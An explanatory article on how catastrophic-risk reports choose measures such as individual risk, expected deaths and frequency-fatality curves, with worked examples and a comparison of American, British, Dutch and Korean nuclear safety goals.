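# How catastrophic-risk reports choose and compare measures of risk

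## What a risk figure contains

A catastrophic-risk report estimates how likely a technology or natural hazard is to cause large-scale harm, and usually compares that estimate with another risk so that readers can judge its size. Engineers and regulators have written such reports about nuclear reactors since the 1970s, and they use similar methods for chemical works and flood defences. Developers of artificial intelligence now publish risk reports too. The headline figure in any of these reports, such as "one in a million a year", depends on choices that the number doesn't show: which harm the analysts counted, among which people, over what period, per year or per plant or per ton of product, and compared with what. Because of these choices, two analysts who agree on every fact about a hazard can publish figures that differ by a factor of a hundred, even if neither has made a mistake.

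A hazard is a possible source of harm, and a risk also includes the probability of that harm. In an example from the National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, two coasts face equally severe hurricanes, one coast every 20 years and the other every 200. The hazard is the same, but the second coast has a tenth of the risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), whose definition appears in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, describe a risk as a set of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. Under this definition, a risk figure is a summary of that set.

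*An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life*, a review by Jonkman and colleagues, covers about 25 measures that analysts can use to summarise a risk. *Potential Exposure in Nuclear Safety* (1995), by the safety advisers of the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommends that analysts list the possible events with their probabilities and consequences instead of representing a risk with a single number. This advice is good but hard to follow, and the same document also recommends limits in the form of single numbers.

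### The example plant

The choices are easier to see in a simple example with invented numbers. Suppose a plant (the "example plant") has one serious accident every 1,000 years on average. Within a few weeks, the accident kills 100 of the 10,000 people who live nearby. Over the following decades, it kills another 900 people through cancer, spread evenly across a region of a million people that includes those living nearby.

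The 100 are *early deaths*, which occur soon after the event, usually within a year. Other documents call them acute, prompt or immediate fatalities. The 900 are *latent deaths*, which the accident causes but which occur years later, typically from cancer. For radiation, this distinction has a biological basis. The IAEA explains that a very large dose destroys vital tissue and kills within weeks or months, while a smaller dose only raises the chance of a cancer that may take decades to appear.

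*Individual risk* is the chance that one specified or average person dies from a hazard in a year. Here it equals the yearly frequency of the accident times the share of people whom the accident kills. For early deaths among the neighbours:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{100}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}\ \text{a year}$$

Now average the same 100 deaths over the whole region:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\ \text{a year}$$

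The plant is equally safe in both calculations, but the second average is a hundred times lower because it includes 990,000 people who live too far away to die early from an accident there.

*Expected deaths* are the average number of deaths per year. To find them, multiply the deaths in each outcome by that outcome's frequency and add the results. The example plant has 0.1 expected early deaths and 0.9 expected latent deaths a year. Engineers also call this quantity the potential loss of life, and NTNU's *Risk Metrics*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a shortcut for a workplace: the number of people times the individual risk. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, extend the shortcut to a map, where $IR(x,y)$ is the individual risk at a point and $m(x,y)$ the population density there:

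$$E=\iint_A IR(x,y)\,m(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Counting people over a wider area can lower the average risk per person, but it can't lower the number of expected deaths. If 10,000 neighbours each face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 0.1 early deaths a year. It is the same for a million residents who each face a risk of 1 in 10 million.

*Societal risk* is how often a hazard kills given numbers of people in a whole population, so it shows the size of an accident, which expected deaths do not. For the example plant, it is 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years. Where accidents of many sizes are possible, analysts usually draw societal risk as a frequency–fatality curve. Definitions of the term vary. The glossary in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* treats it as a synonym of "group risk", while the IAEA uses it for the total impact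 of an accident, including food bans and the capital value of the installation.

| Figure for the example plant | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Early individual risk, neighbours | 1 in 100,000 a year | How much danger does the plant bring to someone who lives beside it? |
| Early individual risk, whole region | 1 in 10 million a year | What is the average resident's chance of an early death from the plant? |
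| Latent individual risk, whole region | 9 in 10 million per year of operation | How likely is a resident to die of cancer, eventually, because the plant ran this year? |
| Expected early deaths | 0.1 a year | How many people does the plant kill quickly, on a very long average? |
| Expected latent deaths | 0.9 a year | How many does it kill slowly, on the same average? |
| Societal risk | 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years | How large a disaster might the region face, and how often? |

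Every value in the table is correct, and the plant's owner and its opponents could each quote a different row in good faith. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* links individual risk to equity (how harm is distributed across a population) and societal risk to total effect. The second row is the weakest by that standard because it averages over a million people, nearly all of whom bear none of the early risk, and so hides the unequal burden that individual risk should show.

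### Whose death, over how long, and per what

The neighbours' figure is also an average. If all 100 early deaths fall among the 1,000 people closest to the fence, their individual risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the neighbourhood's. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore wants employers to define a hypothetical person, such as the most exposed person or someone living at a fixed point, and assess the risk to them. NTNU distinguishes the risk to a person from the risk at a place. The risk at a place is calculated for someone who stays there unprotected all year. An analyst can use it to draw contours of equal risk around a plant, but the contours don't show whether anybody lives inside them.

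Time enters a risk figure twice. There is the period of exposure, the years during which the plant runs and people live near it. If accidents occur independently at a constant average frequency $f$, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is

$$1-e^{-ft}$$

and this stays close to $ft$ while $ft$ is below about 0.1. Over a 40-year life the example plant has roughly a 4% chance of its accident. IAEA does the sum for a more frequent accident, 2 in 1,000 a year, and gets about one chance in ten over 40 years (the formula gives nearly 8%), which it thinks people would probably not tolerate. The yearly figure sounds far milder.

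Frequency and probability are different quantities: a frequency, unlike a probability, can exceed one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary cross-references the two words partly because people have confused them. The Danish glossary defines expected frequency as a probability. This error is harmless for rare events, because the two numbers are nearly equal.

A risk figure also depends on how long analysts count deaths. Analysts who stop a year after the example plant's accident find 100 deaths, while those who follow the residents for the rest of their lives find 1,000.

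The choice of unit can reverse a trend. In *Science, Values, and Risk*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) cite an example from Wilson and Crouch in which coal mines became much less dangerous per ton of coal between 1950 and 1970 but marginally more dangerous per employee. Both can be true if each employee came to produce far more coal, because deaths per ton equal deaths per employee divided by tons per employee. Kunreuther and Slovic think deaths per ton is the more suitable measure for a nation that must have a certain amount of coal, and deaths per employee for a labour leader. They list nine ways to express a risk of death, including deaths per facility and deaths per million dollars of product.

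As with the mines, if the example plant doubles its output without changing its accident frequency, expected deaths per unit of output halve, but no neighbour is any safer. If a hundred such plants were built far apart, the risk per plant would stay the same, but the country should expect an accident every ten years. NTNU considers deaths per 100 million hours of exposure suitable for comparing activities, but this measure gives the same figure for one accident with 100 deaths as for 100 accidents with one death each.

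These units measure no harm other than death. The IAEA lists evacuation, restrictions on food, the relocation of communities and the loss of farmland among the consequences of a reactor accident. If the example plant also had a lesser accident every century that killed nobody but forced all 10,000 neighbours from their homes for a decade, the numbers in the table would not change.

Comparisons go wrong most easily when two figures differ in several ways at once. The Open University's teaching material *Communicating risk* likens the risk of a British nuclear power station having a release that kills 100 people to the risk of dying on a ten-mile cycle ride. The cyclist's figure is one person's chance of death on one trip. The station's figure is the chance of an event that kills 100 people, over an unstated period that could be a year or the station's whole life. Even if the two probabilities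 are equal, the release would kill 100 times as many people.

In *Defining Risk*, Fischhoff, Watson and Hope (1984) call defining risk "a political act" that expresses the definers' values. The coal mine example supports this view. Once analysts have stated their choices, however, the arithmetic has one right answer that others can check, so risk figures need not be arbitrary.

### Recorded deaths and predicted deaths

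A road in the same region that killed one person a year would have the same expected deaths as the example plant, counting early and latent deaths together, and the same individual risk averaged over the million residents. The road would be a *chronic* hazard, which kills steadily but few people per event, while the plant is a *high-consequence* hazard, which kills rarely but many people at a time.

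IAEA considers a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and warns that the resulting average of "one death a year" is often seriously misleading. In any given year, there would be either no deaths or about 1,000. IAEA accepts the average only over periods much longer than the gap between accidents, and only for someone who wants the mean death rate. The warning holds for people near a single plant, but these conditions seem a little strict. An official who oversaw a thousand such plants would see about one accident a year, so the average would describe the deaths per plant over decades quite well.

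According to Kunreuther and Slovic, experts tend to equate riskiness with expected yearly deaths, while the public also weighs catastrophic potential, dread and control. By the experts' measure, the road and the plant are equally risky. Kunreuther and Slovic consider it a question of values whether 50 deaths in separate cars are equivalent to 50 in one air crash, and they do not treat the public's view as a failure to understand the numbers.

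The two kinds of hazard also leave different evidence. An *actuarial* figure comes from recorded deaths. For the road, it is the number of deaths over ten years divided by ten. A *predicted* figure comes from a model, which may be the only option for the example plant. Ten years without an accident are 99% likely if the accident frequency is 1 in 1,000 a year, and still 90% likely if it is 1 in 100. A clean record therefore barely distinguishes this plant from one ten times as dangerous, so analysts have to estimate the frequency from component reliability and expert judgement.

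The distinction between actuarial and predicted figures is not sharp, because any statement of probability rests on a model, even if nobody writes the model down. IAEA points out that past frequencies give a probability for next year only if the events are independent and their average rate is constant. For example, a road's past accident record is a poor guide to next year's accidents if traffic doubles.

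Latent deaths are hard to count even after an accident. Suppose that 200,000 of the million residents would die of cancer anyway. The accident raises the total to about 200,900, but no doctor can tell which 900 deaths it caused. IAEA says that almost all deaths from accidental exposure to radiation are similarly impossible to identify. Comparing the road with the plant therefore means comparing a count with a calculation, and the two figures alone don't show how much less certain the calculation is.

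### The baseline

A *baseline* is the level of risk a report compares its own figure with. One possible baseline is *background risk*, the risk people already bear from all other causes of the same kind. Suppose a typical neighbour of the example plant has a 1 in 100 chance of dying this year from any cause, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident. The plant's early individual risk adds 0.1 per cent to the first risk and 2 per cent to the second.

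*Marginal risk* is the risk that a system or activity adds relative to a stated baseline without it. The baseline risk of a new plant need not be zero, because people would still want what the plant makes and would get it elsewhere. If the plant is expected to kill one person a year, and the source that would otherwise supply the same goods is expected to kill two, opening the plant lowers expected deaths by one a year. Its marginal risk for the region is therefore negative, even though people living next to the plant face more risk than before.

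A writer can change baselines from one sentence to the next. NRC (1980), correspondence from the US regulator, records a claim by its reactor safety advisers that the risk from operating nuclear plants was comparable to, or probably smaller than, that of other existing ways of generating the same electricity. The advisers added that it was comparable to or less than the risk from many other technological activities. Only the comparison with other power sources is relevant to a decision, because something must replace a closed reactor, whereas few people choose between a reactor and an unrelated technology such as an airline. The broader comparison shows at most that the risk is of a familiar size. A commissioner replied asking for the technical basis of the comparison with other power sources.

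A comparison of alternatives can still leave out an important one. The National Academies note that studies comparing coal with nuclear power in the 1970s did not consider slower growth in energy demand. The studies could rank the two kinds of power station by danger, but they included no risk figure for building fewer of both.

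## Risk to one person

The example plant can have only one kind of accident. A real reactor can fail in thousands of ways, and the harm depends on the weather and on where people are at the time, so an analyst who wants one person's risk has to add up many small contributions. For someone at a fixed point $(x,y)$, the sum is

$$IR(x,y)=\sum_i f_i\,p_i(x,y)$$

where $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of accident $i$ and $p_i(x,y)$ is the chance that this accident kills a person at that point. Suppose that a plant has one large release of radioactive material every 100,000 years on average, that the wind carries it over a particular house one time in ten, and that it then kills three in ten of the people there. Given a release, the chance of death at the house is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the individual risk is

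$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 0.03=\frac{3}{10{,}000{,}000}\ \text{a year}$$

This figure measures the risk at a place, so a resident who spends half of each week forty miles away bears about half of it. The average risk is the mean across all residents, and the maximum is the risk to the most exposed resident. Near a reactor, the average can be far below the maximum because the chance of an early death falls steeply with distance.

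### One in five billion

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined possible radioactive releases with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways and estimated the probability and casualties for each combination. For a person living "in the general vicinity of a reactor", it put the chance of death in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year.

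The same summary counts 15 million people within 25 miles of existing or planned US reactor sites. If 1 in 5 billion is their average risk, the expected toll from all 100 plants in the study is

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{5{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.003\ \text{early deaths a year}$$

or one death every 330 years or so. The team expected a core melt, an accident in which the reactor's fuel melts, about once in 200 years across the 100 plants. That works out at 0.6 early deaths per melt, which is plausible given their other findings: the most likely melt would kill nobody quickly, and the worst one they calculated would kill 3,300 people.

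A table in the summary appears to give a very different number, 2 deaths a year from reactors, for the same 15 million people. That figure must measure something else or be a mistake. The team estimates that an accident with ten or more early deaths would happen once in 30,000 years across the 100 plants. Even if every such accident killed 3,300 people, the average would be 0.11 deaths a year, and smaller accidents could add only about 0.05.

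As with the example plant, the regional average is a poor guide to the risk for people living nearby. Suppose only the nearest 15,000 of the 15 million could die early in an accident. Their individual risk would be 1 in 5 million a year, a thousand times the published average, and everyone else's would be zero.

The figure is also lower because it leaves out latent deaths and because the team assumed in its model that many people would get out of the path of the release, at speeds taken from evacuations in non-nuclear emergencies.

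### The American objectives of 1986

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, a presidential commission made recommendations that led the NRC to state how safe it wanted reactors to be. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) traces the resulting 1986 policy, which sets two qualitative goals. The first is that individuals should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from a nuclear plant. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

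The NRC then set two numerical objectives, so that analysts could judge whether plants were meeting the goals. Both take background risk as the baseline:

- For an average individual near a plant, the risk of early death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of early death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

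Kim and Kim (2018), in *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants*, give the American death rates behind the usual figures: about 5 in 10,000 people a year for accidents, and 19 in 10,000 for cancer. The rest is multiplication:

$$0.001\times\frac{5}{10{,}000}=\frac{5}{10{,}000{,}000}\ \text{a year (early death)}$$

$$0.001\times\frac{19}{10{,}000}\approx\frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}\ \text{a year (cancer)}$$

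Analysts average the early risk over people living within one mile of the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that its operator controls. They average the cancer risk over everyone within ten miles of the site. Averaging the early risk over ten miles would dilute it, because a ten-mile circle has a hundred times the area of a one-mile circle.

Because the 1975 figure is an average over 25 miles, comparing it with the early-death objective can also overstate the safety margin. The figure, 1 in 5 billion, is 2,500 times lower than the objective of 1 in 2 million. In the invented case where only the nearest 15,000 people are in danger, their risk is 1 in 5 million, which is only 2.5 times lower than the objective.

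Even within a mile, limiting the average risk does not limit the risk to the most exposed person. The problem is worse for cancer, because a plant could meet the ten-mile objective while people at the fence faced a risk several times 2 in a million, as long as people eight miles away faced less.

Whether the right share is 0.1% or something else depends on how small an added risk the neighbours should be able to ignore, and health statistics cannot settle that. The NRC thought 0.1% suited both of its goals, and added that a plant exceeding it would not necessarily impose a significant additional risk. According to Kim and Kim, many industry commenters preferred 1%, which would have made both objectives ten times looser.

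The choice of baseline was also open to dispute. The NRC's goal includes a comparison with competing ways to generate electricity, but neither numerical objective measures it. *Safety Goals* (2009), a chapter of Canadian teaching material on reactor safety, calls a comparison with other energy sources "much more logical" because they make the same product. It explains the comparison with all other risks as a way to reassure a public that regards nuclear power as new and special.

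### When background rates change

An objective set as a percentage of the death rate changes when that rate changes. The table of accident deaths in NRC's 1975 study puts an American's chance of accidental death in 1969 at 1 in 1,600, and 0.1% of that is about 6 in 10 million. In Canada in 1997, accidents killed 27.6 people per 100,000, so the same rule would give about 3 in 10 million. A reactor with an early individual risk of 4 in 10 million would meet the objective based on the American rate but not the one based on the Canadian rate.

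Changes over time have similarly odd effects. Safer roads would tighten the early-death objective, and a rise in cancer would loosen the cancer objective, even if reactors stayed exactly the same. Kim and Kim calculate Korean values of about 6 in 10 million for early death and 1 in a million for cancer. They expect reactors there to gain margin on the cancer objective as the cancer rate from other causes rises. Regulators can avoid this by keeping the numbers fixed, as they generally do in the United States at 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for cancer, but fixed numbers gradually stop equalling 0.1% of the current risks.

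Background risk also differs between people at any one time. The Canadian accident rate was almost twice as high for men as for women, so a plant that added the same amount of risk to a husband and wife would raise her risk by nearly twice the percentage it raised his.

### Checking a reactor against the objectives

To check a plant against the health objectives directly, an analyst has to trace the effects of each accident from the reactor to the people outside. This is very difficult, according to White, so NRC staff developed substitutes that concern only the reactor. The two in common use are a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year and a large early release frequency of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. "Early" usually means before the authorities have had time to protect the people nearby.

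Kim and Kim reproduce an NRC calculation that connects the substitutes to the objectives. The calculation uses the highest chances of death from a 1990 study of five American plants: 0.03 for early death within a mile, given a large early release, and 0.004 for fatal cancer within ten miles, given core damage.

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 0.03=\frac{3}{10{,}000{,}000}\ \text{a year (early death)}$$

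$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 0.004=\frac{4}{10{,}000{,}000}\ \text{a year (cancer)}$$

A plant that only just meets both substitutes therefore uses up 60% of the early-death objective but 20% of the cancer objective. On these figures, the early-death objective is harder to meet.

The limit on how often large releases may occur depends heavily on the chance that a release kills the most exposed person. *Safety Goals* derives an illustrative limit of 3 in a million a year on that person's risk of death, using 1% of the Canadian accident rate, and then uses the same number as the limit on large releases. This in effect assumes that every large release kills that person. With the American chance of 0.03, the same individual limit would allow a large release once in 10,000 years, about 33 times as often.

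According to White, NRC staff based the substitutes on one kind of reactor, a large water-cooled plant with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts. A 5-megawatt microreactor would contain several orders of magnitude less radioactive material, so the same frequency of core damage would mean far less danger to people living nearby.

### British, Dutch and other limits

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Only four countries in its tables have criteria for an individual's risk of death.

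| Country | Individual risk a year | Deaths counted | Scope of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 in 10 million | Early | Average person within one mile of the exclusion area |
| United States | 2 in 1 million | Cancer | Average person within ten miles of the site |
| Britain | 1 in 10,000 (level); 1 in 1 million (objective) | Deaths off-site | All reactors on the site |
| Netherlands | 1 in 1 million | Early and latent | People off-site |
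| South Korea | 5 in 10 million | Early | Each reactor separately |
| South Korea | 1 in 1 million | Latent | Each reactor separately |

The American objectives are more fairly compared with Britain's 1 in a million than with its 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times the American early-death objective. The British regulator expects the risk from new facilities to be no higher than 1 in 10,000, and operators must still reduce it further so far as is reasonably practicable. Once the risk is below 1 in a million, the regulator will generally not put its own effort into seeking further improvements.

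The Dutch figure covers latent as well as early deaths, so it is stricter than it looks. If an American plant exactly met both US objectives, and its cancer risk were the same throughout the ten miles, a person within a mile would face a combined risk of 2.5 in a million a year, two and a half times the Dutch figure.

Whether risk is counted per reactor or per site can matter even more. Six Korean reactors on one site could each meet the early-death criterion but together, if their risks simply added up, give the same neighbour a 3 in a million chance of early death each year. Gordon and colleagues trace the growing interest in whole-site figures to the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, which involved several reactors at once.

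Most regulators in the survey do not limit individual risk. They set criteria for core damage, often 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and for releases of radioactive material. The regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

### Evacuation and the case for a wider goal

An operator can lower individual risk by making accidents rarer or by making sure nobody is nearby when one happens, and the formula counts both equally. Mubayi and Youngblood (2021) argue that this leaves a serious gap in the American objectives. Recent assessments assume that people close to a plant will very probably leave before any release, and on that assumption, plants meet both objectives by large margins. At Fukushima, radiation caused no early deaths, and experts expect no measurable rise in Japanese cancer rates, but the accident forced many people out of their homes for long periods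 and caused heavy property damage and clean-up costs.

Mubayi and Youngblood conclude that Fukushima-type accidents with evacuation would satisfy the objectives "regardless of accident probability". An earlier conference version, *Re-Evaluating the Current Safety Goals* (2019), made the claim without the words "with evacuation", but the whole argument depends on evacuation. Suppose evacuation cuts a neighbour's chance of early death in an accident to 1 in a million. An accident every two years would then produce an individual risk of 5 in 10 million a year, which equals the American objective.

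"Regardless" is still a little too strong, because frequent enough accidents would exceed the cancer objective. If each accident left everyone within ten miles with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal cancer, the objective would allow one accident every 50 years. But no country would tolerate emptying a region that often, so the criticism holds.

*Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety* (Bier, Corradini and colleagues, 2014) estimates how large the neglected harm could be. It estimates that nearly 500,000 people were evacuated around Fukushima and that about 150,000 of them still could not return two years later. It also cites an estimate that the evacuation itself killed more people than radiation-induced cancer eventually will. Youngblood is a co-author of this paper too, so it is not independent support.

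They then modelled severe accidents at five American sites, using the weather on 24 dates in 2011 and 2012, and counted the people who would have to leave home for at least a year under federal radiation guidelines. For the worst accident they modelled at the most populous site, the number was usually between 300,000 and 1 million, and in a quarter of the weather conditions it was above 1 million. At a sparsely populated southern site, it was about 80 or fewer in nearly all cases. They left out a type of accident with larger releases, so these are not worst cases.

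Individual risk would not distinguish between the two sites even if nobody moved. Two plants could each put a cancer risk of 2 in a million a year on everyone within ten miles. If 10,000 people live that close to one and a million live that close to the other, the first would cause an expected 0.02 cancer deaths a year and the second would cause 2, but both would meet the objective. The NRC's own safety advisers complained that this gives no incentive to build in remote places. Limits on the number of people an accident may kill would address the difference in deaths but not the displacement.

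*Safety Goals* gives a reasonable defence of limits on individual risk. It argues that if Chernobyl's designers and operators had adequately protected the most exposed members of the public, they would also have protected society at large. This is true if the protection comes from preventing the release, but not if it comes from moving people away, because the release would still contaminate their homes and land.

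The substitutes close part of the gap in practice. A plant that melted its core every 50 years would exceed the core damage criterion of 1 in 10,000 a year by a factor of 200, even if everyone nearby evacuated safely. But the criterion is the same for a reactor beside a city as for one in a desert. The health objectives protect the few people beside a plant, whose losses would hardly register in a measure of total disruption across the region. Mubayi and Youngblood want to keep the health objectives and add a societal goal.

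### The objectives in current US rules

The 1986 objectives have never been a formal licensing requirement. NRC staff wrote drafts of Part 53, a new set of licensing rules meant for any type of reactor, that would have required applicants to show that their plants met the objectives. White, whose organisation had urged the NRC to use a more flexible approach, reports that all four commissioners rejected the requirement. Christopher Hanson, then the chair, thought a single compulsory measure could be needlessly inflexible. Commissioner Annie Caputo wanted to remove the objectives from the rule but keep them as "a gauge of safety significance". In March 2024 the commissioners told staff to require a "comprehensive plant risk metric" instead, which would approximate the total risk from a plant.

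The NRC approved the final Part 53 rule in March 2026. Applicants under the rule propose their own comprehensive risk metrics and corresponding performance objectives, according to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*. The rule is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain open. The health objectives were only guidance under those routes, so no US licensing route appears to require them.

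Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite large parts of its licensing rules, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final version before the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027. The proposal extends to Part 100, the siting rules. Bier and colleagues cite a provision there under which a reactor may have to be farther from a very large city because of the total radiation dose the city's population could receive. The individual health objectives do not account for this total dose.

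## Risk to society: expected deaths and frequency–fatality curves

To distinguish the risk to society from a reactor beside a city from that of one in a desert, an analyst has to estimate how many people an accident at each could kill, and how often such accidents would happen. Analysts usually present these estimates as a *frequency–fatality curve*, or F–N curve, which plots $F(N)$, the yearly frequency of events that kill $N$ or more people, against $N$.

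### From a list of accidents to a curve

The analyst begins with a list of possible accidents, in which accident $i$ has a yearly frequency $f_i$ and kills $n_i$ people. For each $N$, the analyst then adds up the frequencies of all the accidents with at least $N$ deaths:

$$F(N)=\sum_{i\,:\,n_i\ge N} f_i$$

Suppose that a chemical works can have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency |
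|---|---|---|
| Leak | 5 | 1 in 100 a year |
| Fire | 50 | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Toxic cloud | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 a year |

All three accidents kill at least one person, so $F(1)$ is 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001, or 0.0111 a year, and the curve stays at that value up to five deaths. From 6 to 50 deaths, only the fire and the cloud count, which gives 0.0011 a year. From 51 to 1,000, only the cloud counts, at 0.0001 a year, and above 1,000 the frequency is zero. The curve therefore falls in steps. A reactor study lists thousands of accidents, so the steps become too small to see.

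$F(50)$ for this works, the frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more people, is 0.0011 a year. This is slightly more than the frequency of the fire because it includes the cloud. A graph of the frequency of exactly $N$ deaths would be of little use for a real plant, because an accident that kills exactly 137 people is extremely unlikely even if accidents of about that size are not.

Adding up $F(N)$ over every whole number from 1 upward gives the expected deaths:

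$$\sum_{N=1}^{\infty}F(N)=\sum_i f_i\,n_i$$

The two sides are equal because an accident that kills 50 people counts towards $F(1)$, $F(2)$ and so on up to $F(50)$, and so adds its own frequency to the total 50 times. For the chemical works, the staircase gives

$$5\times0.0111+45\times0.0011+950\times0.0001=0.2\ \text{deaths a year}$$

and multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency gives 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1, which is also 0.2.

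Readers can't judge this total by eye, because analysts nearly always draw both axes on logarithmic scales to fit small and large accidents on one page. On such a graph, the stretch from 501 to 1,000 deaths takes up a tenth of the width between 1 and 1,000 but accounts for a quarter of the works' expected deaths.

Two hazards with the same expected deaths can have very different curves. Suppose a country's railway crossings kill one person at a time, 100 times a year, and a large dam bursts once a century on average, killing 10,000 people each time. Both have 100 expected deaths a year. For the crossings, $F(1)$ is 100 a year and $F(2)$ is zero. For the dam, $F(N)$ is 0.01 a year for every $N$ from 1 to 10,000. Over a century, the crossings would kill close to 10,000 people, while there is a 37% chance that the dam would kill nobody.

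The curves for the crossings and the dam intersect between one death and two, so neither lies below the other at every $N$. If one did, that hazard would have fewer expected deaths and fewer disasters of every size, and ranking the two would be easy. Instead, the ranking depends on whether 10,000 deaths in one event are worse than 10,000 deaths one at a time.

### One reactor and a hundred

NRC's Reactor Safety Study gives three points on a curve for a single plant, counting early deaths only. It multiplies the frequencies by 100 to describe the fleet then expected by about 1980.

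| Early deaths in one accident | One plant | 100 plants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million a year | 1 in 30,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 1 million a year |

On this curve, the frequency falls by a factor of only about three between 10 and 100 deaths, then by a factor of ten between 100 and 1,000. The curve ends at 3,300 deaths, with a probability of about 1 in a billion per plant per year.

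These points allow a rough check on the study's figure for individual risk, which implied 0.003 early deaths a year. A smooth curve through the points for 100 plants gives a total of about 0.005 a year. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the two results agree well enough.

Multiplying the frequencies by 100 moves the whole curve up without changing its shape. This is correct if the plants are alike and their accidents are independent. If one earthquake could damage several reactors at the same site, the resulting deaths would all count toward a single event, and the curve would also extend further to the right.

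A limit for each plant can look strict and still permit a good deal of risk to a country, because the total risk grows with the number of plants. Suppose a regulator allows each plant a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an accident with 100 or more early deaths. Every plant in the table just meets this limit. A country with 100 of these plants should expect such an accident once every 100,000 years, and a country with 1,000 should expect one every 10,000 years.

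A limit for the whole fleet would prevent this, but someone would have to divide the allowance among the plants. Each new reactor would shrink the share of the existing ones, so an old plant could exceed its limit because a competitor had opened a new one. Such a limit is awkward to enforce, which helps explain why regulators tend to set limits for a plant or a site. Someone deciding how many plants a country should build still needs the curve for the whole fleet.

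NRC's summary warns against multiplying the figures for one plant by 1,000 to predict the risk in the year 2000, because later reactors would probably be safer, as later cars and aircraft were. That is a fair point about reactors not yet designed, but the average risk per reactor would have to fall to a tenth for 1,000 reactors to pose no more risk than 100 did.

### Criterion lines and their slopes

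A *criterion line* is a line on the graph above which a regulator treats the risk as too high. It usually has the form

$$F(N)\le\frac{C}{N^{a}}$$

where $C$ sets the height of the line and $a$ its steepness. Taking logarithms gives $\log F=\log C-a\log N$, so on logarithmic axes the limit is a straight line sloping downwards, and engineers call $a$ its slope.

With a slope of 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. Frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same at every point on the line, as Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*, and TU Delft calls the line "risk neutral". With a slope of 2, such an accident must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls this line "risk averse" and attributes it to the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths.

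"Risk neutral" is accurate only for a hazard that has one size of accident. Take a line with a slope of 1 and $C$ = 0.01. A plant whose only accident kills 100 people may have it once in 10,000 years, which makes 0.01 expected deaths a year. Another plant could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, with a curve that runs exactly along the line. Its expected deaths are

$$0.01\times\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{1000}\right)\approx0.075\ \text{a year}$$

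so it kills seven times as many people on average and meets the same limit. The sum keeps growing, slowly, as the largest possible accident grows. With a slope of 2 the sum is $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$, which never exceeds 1.65, so the line does put a ceiling on expected deaths.

### The British and Dutch criteria

The American health objectives of 1986 set no limit on the size of an accident, but Britain has had such a limit for chemical plants and similar sites for decades. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposed treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

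The limit comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, which had several hazardous installations near people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. A government advisory committee later endorsed the same limit for the transport of dangerous goods. HSE says that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. That seems right, since ministers might accept a different level of risk from a football ground than from an oil terminal.

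The example plant from the first section would fail this test. It kills 100 people quickly once in 1,000 years, five times as often as the test allows. But an average neighbour's risk of early death, 1 in 100,000 a year, is well inside Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE says that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite", partly because hazards that come near them also raise concerns across society, which often influence the decision more.

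HSE's criterion is a single point, and the document refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it to accidents of other sizes. The limits for those accidents depend heavily on the slope used, as the middle columns of this table show. The last column shows a limit for nuclear plants in the Netherlands, which Gordon and colleagues give as $0.001/n^2$ a year for accidents with more than ten deaths.

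| Deaths | British point, slope 1 | British point, slope 2 | Dutch nuclear line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 200 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
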